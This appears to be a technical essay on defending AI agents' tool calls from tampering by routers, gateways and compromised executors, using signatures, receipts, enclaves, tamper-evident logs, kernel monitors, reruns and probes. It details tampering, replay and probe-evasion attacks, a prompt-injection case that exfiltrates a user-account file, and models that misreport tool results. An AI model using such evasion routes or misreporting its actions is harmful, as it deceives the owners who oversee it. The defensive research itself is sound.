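A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same text always has the same hash, but changing 90 to 9 in the text produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash.

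Anyone can calculate a hash, so an attacker who changes a command could replace its hash too. A digital signature prevents this with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to calculate the signature from the command, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker without the private key can't sign a new command, even after collecting many signatures on other commands.

Like a comparison of the two logs, a valid signature doesn't show that the command was right for the task.

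### How sign-c works

Luo and colleagues designed sign-c for the connection between the model's provider and the client, where a router can read and change everything. They took the idea from DKIM, a standard that lets a mail provider sign parts of an email before other servers relay it. Sign-c adds a signing gateway on the provider's side of the router and a small program called a shim beside the agent.

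1. The shim signs the agent's request, and the signing gateway checks that signature before the model receives the request.
2. The model responds. The gateway reduces the response to the parts that determine what the client does next: the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, which marks why the model stopped. It writes these in a standard form.
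3. The gateway combines the result with the request and two numbers that identify the session and the turn.
4. The gateway signs this combination with its private key and sends the signature along with the response.
5. The shim rebuilds the combination from its own session and turn numbers, the request it sent and the response it received. It lets the agent act only if the signature is valid for exactly that combination.

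In symbols, the gateway signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that the client will act on, *κ* puts each into standard form and *H* is a hash function.

Suppose the client runs the backup deletion itself, and a router changes the limit from 90 to 9 before the command reaches the client. The shim computes a different hash for the altered command, finds that the signature doesn't match, and discards the response before anything is deleted.

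The check has to include the user's request. Otherwise, the router could rewrite the request to ask for a nine-day limit, and the model itself would issue that harmful command, which would carry a genuine signature.

An optional layer encrypts the message body between the shim and the signing gateway but leaves the routing fields readable.

### Reformatting, missing signatures and replays

Honest routers change responses too. They may reorder fields, alter spacing or reassemble a response that arrived in pieces. For example, these two lines are the same order:

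`{"tool": "delete_backups", "older_than_days": 90}`
`{"older_than_days": 90, "tool": "delete_backups"}`

The two lines have different bytes, so their hashes differ too. If the gateway signed the raw bytes, the shim would reject the second line even though nobody had tampered with it. Converting both lines to the same standard form before hashing removes the difference.

Luo and colleagues tested how much of a response to sign, using 439 pairs of honest and tampered solutions to programming exercises. Signatures that left out the tool call missed all of the tampering. When signatures covered both the tool call and the model's prose, the shim rejected every honest response that a router had reformatted. Signatures on raw bytes failed if the router reordered even one field. Only signatures on the standard form of the tool calls and finish reason caught all the tampering without rejecting honest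 responses.

A router that can't forge a signature could delete it instead. The attack would succeed if the shim accepted unsigned responses on the assumption that some providers don't sign. The shim therefore needs to know in advance which providers sign, and must treat a missing signature from any of them as a failure. The router can still refuse to forward a response, but the user will notice.

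The shim must also get the provider's public key and signing policy without relying on the router. It can fetch them directly from the provider's website. On a network where all traffic passes through the router, the shim's installer can include them, much as browsers ship with a list of websites that require encryption. Including them in the installer doesn't work if the router's owner also supplies the installer, so a reseller's customers would need to get the shim from someone other than the reseller.

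The session and turn numbers prevent replay. Suppose the owner once asked for a nine-day limit, and the router kept the model's signed order. Months later, the router returns that order in place of a new one for 90 days. The signature is genuine, but it covers the old session and turn numbers, which don't match the shim's current ones. The hash of the request also prevents the router from swapping the answers to two different requests.

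### Test results and limits

In the earlier tests, the shim rejected all 353 tampered programming solutions and all 58 tampered Django patches. It accepted all the matching originals, as well as 694 honest responses on AgentDojo. Because the check is an exact comparison, we would expect these results if the software has no bugs. Unlike a detector's recall, they don't measure how well the shim recognises attacks.

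The tests found no false rejections, but that result is less certain to hold for other routers. Even if the 694 responses were a random sample of all traffic, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as 0.4%. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing on one open-source router, new-api. Some routers also routinely reassemble streams or convert between providers' formats, which the tests did not cover.

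Sign-c reduced the success rate of the router's attack on AgentDojo from about 75% to zero. With sign-c, the agent completed 80.9% of its tasks, compared with 87.2% when there was neither an attack nor a defence. That gap is about six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, so ordinary variation between runs could explain it. Some agents may also have failed to recover after the shim discarded a response.

| Step | Median time |
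| --- | --- |
| Encrypt the request | 0.29 ms |
| Sign the response | 1.96 ms |
| Check the signature | 0.59 ms |
| Decrypt the response | 0.13 ms |
| Total | 2.97 ms |

The model took a median of 17.8 seconds to respond, so the total is about 0.017% of that time. Signing and checking the request adds another 0.16 milliseconds.

The signature doesn't cover free-form text. A router could leave the order for 90 days unchanged but alter the model's explanation of it or the model's final report to the user. The optional encryption is a kind that detects alteration, so it should reveal such changes. Some agents run code that the model writes in the body of its response instead of in a tool call. Luo and colleagues say the standard form could include that code, but they did not build this version.

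The researchers ran the signing gateway themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any provider has deployed one. They argue that individual providers or users could adopt the scheme without waiting for everyone else. A provider and its customers could, but a user can't adopt it alone, because the response must be signed before it reaches the router.

The scheme also doesn't cover the original backup example, where the malicious gateway sits between the client and a remote tool server. The shim has already accepted the order for 90 days before the gateway receives it. The client would have to sign the order again, and the server would have to check that signature before deleting anything. The server would then reject any order that the gateway had altered or invented. It would still need to recognise orders it had already carried out, or the gateway could make it pay the same invoice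 twice by resending the order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't supply a session number for this, because its July version removed protocol-level sessions and made each request independent.

### Who signs the receipt?

Even if a command is signed, the gateway can still falsify the result. A receipt is a signed record that binds a tool call to its result. How much it proves depends on who signs it, because a signer can attest only to what it received.

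The agent's runtime, the software that executes the model's tool calls, is the easiest place to sign them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a runtime that signs a receipt for every call. Each receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the number of results and the time. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. Other software then compares the model's statements with the receipts.

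Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. The software caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. It caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 87.6% of misstated counts. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

These receipts expose a model that misreports its results, but not a gateway that falsifies them, because the runtime signs whatever result it receives, such as "12 files deleted." Basu excludes compromised tools and stolen keys from the threat model. Basu also says that changing the recorded count would invalidate the signature, but the count is not among the fields listed as signed. Someone could check the count against the signed hash of the output only if they still had the output.

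An attacker who takes over a runtime that holds the key can forge receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the key to a separate proxy process, which starts the tool server and relays its messages. The proxy also removes the key from the settings it passes to the server. Each receipt records whether the call succeeded, failed, was rejected by the server before running, or was interrupted by a server crash. In a test with ten calls of each kind, the proxy classified all 40 correctly.

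This design detects a compromised runtime as well as an unreliable model, provided all the agent's tools go through the proxy. It covers only servers on the same computer unless the owner adds a bridge to remote ones. Maxwell acknowledges that a server that returns a false result still gets a valid receipt for it. A false result from a malicious gateway beyond the proxy would also get a valid receipt.

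Even when receipts are sound, checking what the model writes about them can be difficult. In 60 sessions with real tool servers, Maxwell's software caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of 34 accurate responses. Nearly half of those false alarms involved tool names the software didn't recognise.

In Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives the command signs the receipt. The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

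1. The agent's access token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner. The token's issuer has signed it, so nobody can substitute another key.
2. The service carries out the command and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log.
4. The owner finds the receipts for that token in the log, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

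In the backup example, the receipt would contain the hash of an order for nine days. The owner could hash the agent's order for 90 days and see that the two hashes differ. The receipt doesn't contain the order itself, but here the owner could work it out by hashing the same order with each possible limit from 1 to 102 until one matched. If the gateway sent a second order under the same token, the log would contain a receipt for a call the agent never made. The gateway couldn't rewrite the receipts, because they reach the owner through the log.

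| Signer | Proposal | Exposes false reports by | Does not expose false reports by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's runtime | Basu | The model | The runtime, intermediaries or the service |
| Separate proxy beside the agent | Maxwell | The model or the runtime | The proxy, intermediaries beyond it or the service |
| Service that runs the command | Figuera | The model, the runtime, its operator or intermediaries | The service |

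Only the last design would reveal the gateway's attack. It would do so after the deletion, and only if the service reported honestly. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log, so speed is not the obstacle. Figuera surveys seven other receipt systems, and in six of them the signer is the agent itself or a platform, proxy or gateway that the agent's operator runs.

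A receipt may be missing because the agent did not call the service, the service failed to publish it, or the log's operator withheld the entry. Someone who needs a complete record has to download the whole log or query several independent logs.

### Running the router in sealed hardware

If a router can't read or change messages, nobody needs to sign them. Xie and colleagues built such a router, called AEGIS. It is unrelated to the AEGIS that checks tool calls against patterns of known attacks.

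Their router handles messages inside an enclave, a region of a computer that even its owner's operating system can't read or modify. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the program running in the enclave. A client uses it in this way:

1. The router's operator publishes the program's source code. The client's owner reviews it, builds the program from it, and records the resulting hash.
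2. At the start of a session, the client sends a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing the program's hash, the random number and a hash of the certificate for the current connection.
3. The client checks all of these. It sends the user's request only if the program is the one its owner reviewed and the connection ends inside that enclave.
4. The enclave forwards the request to a provider on a fixed list and returns the response unchanged.

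The operator's ordinary software still handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account. The provider doesn't have to do anything new, which is the main practical advantage over sign-c. This design also suits streamed responses better than a signature that arrives at the end, because the encrypted connection protects each piece as it arrives, and an agent may act on the first tool call before the response is complete.

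Xie and colleagues tried four attacks: rewriting a tool call, substituting a malicious package, tampering only under certain conditions, and stealing secrets. All four succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

| Request | Median added delay |
| --- | --- |
| Small | 5.7 ms |
| 1 MB | 52 ms |
| 4 MB | 183 ms |

For a small request, an ordinary router running the same relay code added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for the remaining 2.0. Starting a session takes another 12 milliseconds. Calls to real providers took around a second.

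The client no longer has to trust the router's operator, but it has to trust the hardware maker. It also has to trust the review of the code, because an attestation proves only which program is running, not that the program is harmless. The part that handles messages is only 851 lines long, which makes a review feasible. As a trial, the researchers planted ten flaws in the code for two coding agents to find. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, but someone hiding a backdoor would probably disguise it more carefully than the researchers disguised these flaws.

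AEGIS also assumes that nobody can extract secrets from the enclave, either physically or by measuring its side effects on the processor, and that no certificate authority issues a false certificate for the provider. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text. The prototype protects only one router. In a chain of resellers, the next reseller would receive the messages as plain text unless it also ran an enclave that the first could verify.

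### Logs that reveal later edits

A receipt or log entry may sit in storage for months before anyone needs it, and whoever runs the storage could edit it. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash depends on the one before:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the new entry and *hᵢ* is the hash stored with it. If someone changes the third of 100 entries, the hashes from the third onwards no longer match. That person could recalculate them all, but the final hash would then differ from the original. Somebody else needs a copy of the original final hash to detect this. Without that copy, the log's operator could also remove the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still consistent.

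Many logs use a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The operator can prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes. Maxwell tested such a log with 200 receipts. The log accepted all the originals and rejected all 200 altered copies.

Sello records receipts in a public log, and independent witnesses also sign the log's final hash. The log records when it received each receipt, which helps if an attacker steals a service's signing key. The attacker can write any date in a forged receipt but can't change the log's record of when it arrived. Owners can reject any receipt signed with the stolen key that the log received after the service cancelled that key. Forged receipts that the log received between the theft and the cancellation would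 still pass.

If an entry was false when it was written, a hash chain preserves it as faithfully as a true one. A later check will confirm that nobody has edited the entry since, which could make the false record more convincing.

### Adoption by late 2026

No major model provider is known to sign its tool calls. Luo and colleagues found that providers included nothing in a response that would let a client verify it, and that Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue acted on tool calls without checking their origin. They proposed that providers put a signature in a new response header, which older clients could ignore. Their study dates from earlier in 2026, and no provider appears to have announced signing since.

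MCP had not adopted signed tool calls either. The example tool call in the announcement of the July version has no signature. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, a May list of accepted and final changes, has 36 entries, none about signing messages. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) set out plans to improve how servers recognise agents, including finishing the addition of DPoP, a standard by which a client proves that it holds the key belonging to its access token.

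DPoP makes a stolen token much less useful, but it wouldn't stop the backup attack. The client's proof covers a request's address and method, not its body, so a gateway could change 90 to 9 and forward the proof unchanged. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) likewise describes the protocol's security changes up to November as changes to authentication. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the July version leaves more enforcement to developers and the systems at each end.

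*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes going further by wrapping each MCP message in a signed envelope with a timestamp and a number that the sender uses only once. This is close to what the backup server would need, but it is an individual's draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many internet standards. Another IETF draft, *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), defines signed records of whether a policy allowed a tool call. These records contain the tool's name, the decision and the time, but not the raw arguments. A record with only those fields would be the same whether the limit was 9 days or 90.

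An add-on called Signet signs tool calls in Claude Code and Codex. It signs them on the user's computer, after the response has passed through any router, so it would give a valid signature to a command that the router had altered.

Another obstacle to receipts from services is that the service does the work while the agent's owner gets most of the benefit. Figuera says no services use Sello in 2026, and expects that to change only if regulators require receipts, payment systems require them for settlement, or customers pay more for services that provide them.

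## What can be checked when the executor itself reports falsely?

A signature shows who sent a message but doesn't prove that the message is true. Suppose an attacker takes over the program that deletes the backups, instead of the gateway in front of it. The program receives the agent's validly signed order to delete backups older than 90 days, but deletes every backup older than 9 days. It then returns "12 files deleted" with a signed receipt for the 90-day order. Comparing the agent's log with the program's log doesn't reveal the tampering, because both show a 90-day limit and 12 deletions.

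Signed reports would not have exposed Stuxnet's valve attack either. Its code ran on the controller, so the controller would have sent the looped readings with valid signatures.

Figuera suggests guarding against false receipts by relying on several independent services. For example, if another company stores the backup files, its records would contain 93 deletions and contradict the backup program's receipt. This fails if the services collude, and Figuera describes it as an extra layer of defence, not a guarantee.

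### A monitor that learns from honest results

A detector trained on logs can sometimes catch an executor that starts to report falsely. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with tool servers that returned true results at first and false ones later in the session. A monitor learned from the early results what was normal, such as the usual range of a number. It reduced the attacks' success rate from 69.5% to 42.7% of the sessions in which the agent received a tampered result. The 42.7% overstates how many attacks went unnoticed, because in some of them the server withheld data, which an alarm can't restore.

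When a server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price, the monitor reduced the attack's success rate only from 90.6% to 74.0%. Like replayed sensor readings, the data was real but presented in the wrong context.

The monitor also wrongly flagged 7.7% of untampered calls. If those errors were independent, about 70% of untampered sessions with 15 calls would contain at least one false alarm. The tasks mainly involved retrieving information, so the study doesn't show how the monitor would handle a false report about a deletion.

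### Reading the result by another route

An independent measurement is an observation of what happened that doesn't pass through the suspected component. Which measurements qualify depends on how much the attacker controls.

| Source | Reliable if the attacker controls the backup program? | Reliable if the attacker controls the whole server? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File listing from the backup program | No | No |
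| Deletions recorded by the server's operating system | Yes | No |
| Listing or records from a separate storage provider | Yes | Yes |

Several recent systems use the operating system to observe agents. They rely on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used it to connect a model's responses with what happened on the agent's computer. Their software reads the decrypted traffic between the agent and the model's provider, and records events such as opening a file or starting a program. It links an event to a response using three clues:

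- The program responsible is the agent or one that the agent started, directly or indirectly.
- The event happened within a fraction of a second after the response.
- The event includes a file name, web address or command from the response.

In one case study, a coding agent followed a project's instructions to a web page containing a hidden prompt injection, then sent a system file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model identified the attack from them. In other case studies, AgentSight revealed an agent repeating a failed search and six agents blocking each other's access to files. The software slowed three coding tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, based on only three runs of each task with it and three without.

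None of these cases involved an executor that reported falsely. AgentSight also reads the response as the client received it, so if a router had already changed a command, it would still match the events. When the tool is on a remote server, the monitor has to run there, because the agent's computer has no record of the files the server deleted.

Kernel records can include activity that the agent's log lacks. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent start a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program read later. Agent-Warden linked that read to the agent in all 120 runs, while an ordinary logging tool for agents did not. It slowed test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. However, the researchers wrote the script and knew what the record should contain. The software tracks six operations, including reading, writing and renaming files, but not deleting them,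 so it would need an extension to record the backup attack.

Such records take some work to interpret because, as *guardscope* (2026) explains, a kernel event doesn't show which tool call caused it or what data a program read or wrote, and events from unrelated programs appear in the same record. This is less of a problem for the backups, since the owner only needs to know which files disappeared from one folder.

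Recording events costs little, but having a language model judge them can be expensive. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes software that uses a model to judge an agent's riskier system calls. On ordinary coding tasks, it raised costs by 38% and running time by 79%. A similar system, AgentSentinel, raised them by 364% and 356%. Comparing a list of deleted files with the command the agent gave doesn't require a model.

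### Checking the state after a command

An owner can also check the outcome directly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the reply to a command from the command's effect. If a reply is unclear, for example because the connection timed out, the software runs a read-only query to check whether the command worked before trying again. In tests on two simulated office tasks with frequent faults, agents that simply retried performed an action twice in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. With the check, the rate was 20% on both.

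The faults in that study were accidental, and the software accepts a clear report of success without checking it, so it would accept a false "12 files deleted". Catching an executor that reports falsely requires running the query after replies that report success, too.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) includes tests in which a tool's reply was wrong about the outcome, such as a success message when the requested change had not happened. Checking the real state raised the average score for correct final claims by 0.28 across 144 matched pairs of runs. The score rose by 0.48 for DeepSeek and 0.35 for Qwen, but did not rise for GPT.

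The query must also cover everything that matters. After the backup attack, no backup is older than 90 days, so a query that checks only for older backups would pass. The owner also has to check that the 90 newer backups still exist. Some storage systems continue to show the old state for a while after a change, so the timing of the query matters too.

### Rerunning the command in a clean copy

Rerunning a command on a clean copy of the tool works best for commands that only return information, such as a calculation or a search of a fixed set of documents. If a command changes something, the owner also has to compare the resulting state, as with the gateway's hidden second order.

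In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 16 tasks involving tools such as unit converters and medical calculators, and replaced some of the tools with versions that returned wrong values. They then reran 1,476 of the agent's calls on trusted servers and found that 93 had returned wrong values, affecting 15 of the 16 tasks. The benchmark's scoring had counted every task as a success. When the tools were genuine, reruns of 1,388 calls produced no false alarms.

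To get that clean result, the researchers started fresh servers for each task because some tools' answers depended on earlier calls. They also reran each task's calls twice and ignored any value that differed between the reruns, so the comparison could not detect tampering with those values.

Many tools don't return the same answer twice. Chen and colleagues sent identical requests three times to 59 tools from published MCP servers and compared the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps. Only 35 tools gave the same answers each time, and ten of those returned only errors. Another 16, including tools for weather and document search, gave varying answers, and the remaining eight failed on every request. An exact comparison would therefore have been useful for about 25 of the 59 tools.

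A tool that gives consistent results today may give different ones later. Over eleven weeks, seven of the 59 tools began returning different results, although their version numbers stayed the same. Three of them changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, probably because reinstalling brought in a newer version of another software component. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these changes. A clean copy can therefore return different results from a tool that hasn't been tampered with, especially if the owner installed them at different times.

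The owner can't safely repeat a payment, and rerunning it in a test account would show only what the payment service should do, not what it did with the real money.

The copy also has to be free of the attacker's changes. If the attacker has changed the backup program, duplicating the server's disk copies the malicious program too, and both versions can report the same false result, as two computers infected with fast16 can. The owner needs to install the program from a trusted source and copy only the data from the server.

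### Unpredictable requests with known answers

A random probe is the counterpart of a physical watermark. The owner sends an unpredictable request whose correct answer they already know, or one whose answer must reflect a fresh random value. For example, the owner could use a separate connection to put a random number of old dummy files, say 17, in a test folder and then order a clean-up. A replayed "12 files deleted" would be wrong, and the owner could also check that the right files had gone.

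Suppose a fraction *p* of all calls are probes, and the attacker falsifies *k* calls without being able to tell which are probes. Each falsified call has a chance of 1 − *p* of being an ordinary call, so the chance of hitting at least one probe is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Share of calls that are probes | 1 falsified call | 5 falsified calls | 20 falsified calls | 100 falsified calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
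| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Probes are much better at exposing repeated tampering than at preventing the first loss. The owner gets a warning before any real harm only if the first falsified call is a probe. The chance of that is *p*, however many calls the attacker plans to falsify. If 5% of calls are probes, the attacker falsifies an average of 19 real calls before falsifying a probe.

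The estimate fails if the tampering is selective. Suppose 500 of 10,000 calls are probes, but all 500 concern the test folder. A program that tampers only with clean-ups of the real backup folder will never falsify a probe, so the chance of detection is zero for any *k*. The chance of detection depends on the share of probes among the calls the attacker wants to falsify. To raise that share, the owner would have to probe the real folder, which could put real files at risk.

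An attacker can also choose when to tamper. The servers in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' study returned untampered results at the start of each session, so they would have passed any probes sent then.

ProbeID is the closest published test of this idea. It records a trusted tool's answers to as many as 512 requests, then sends a secret random selection of those requests to a tool presented as the same one. If a fake tool answers a fixed fraction *ρ* of the requests correctly, *m* random probes expose it with probability 1 − *ρ*ᵐ. In one test, a fake addition tool answered about 89% of the recorded requests correctly. With 16 random probes, ProbeID distinguished it from the genuine tool in 84% of trials, close to the predicted 85%. When the probes were fixed and the attacker had prepared for them, ProbeID never distinguished the two.

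In the test with 16 agent tasks, checking tools this way reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9. Each check took about 500 probes, and 269 checks of genuine tools raised no false alarms. A stricter comparison needed at most 32 probes per check and left 8 tasks affected. In both cases, the remaining wrong values came mainly from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools calculated a property of a matrix stored earlier in the session. The probes named matrices that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error.

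ProbeID sends its probes separately from the agent's work, so an attacker could program a server to return genuine results during a burst of 500 unusual requests. Chen and colleagues don't cover attackers who observe the probes and adapt to them. No published study appears to have mixed random probes into an agent's ordinary calls and tested them against an executor designed to evade them.

Random reruns avoid this problem because the owner can choose which real calls to repeat after the results arrive, so the attacker can't recognise those calls in advance. If the owner reruns a random 5% of calls, the chance of checking at least one of 20 falsified calls is again 64%, even if the attacker tampers selectively. The owner must have kept the starting data for each call, and the clean copy must be able to reproduce the call's result.

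### Saving the backups

The table shows what each method would reveal if the compromised program carried out its attack once.

| Method | Evidence of the attack | Before the files are lost? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh listing from the storage provider | 9 backups remain | No |
| Rerun on a clean copy | 90 backups should remain, which the owner compares with the real listing | No |
| Probes in 5% of calls | A wrong result, if the program attacks a probe | 5% chance, or none if the attacker avoids probes |

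None of the three would reliably have caught the attack before the files were lost. Independent measurement could, if the owner checked before the deletion became permanent. For example, if the storage provider kept deleted files for a week, a listing the next day would reveal that 81 backups that should still exist were missing, and the owner could restore them.

The owner could also have the suspect program work on a copy of the backup folder. The owner's software would list the files left in the copy, confirm they were the right 90, and only then delete the other 12 from the original. A monitor in the server's operating system could block any deletion outside those 12 files, provided it received the agent's order by a route the backup program could not change.

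All of these arrangements require the owner to limit what the backup program can do. A program with full access to the storage account can erase the retained files, or bypass the copy and delete the originals.
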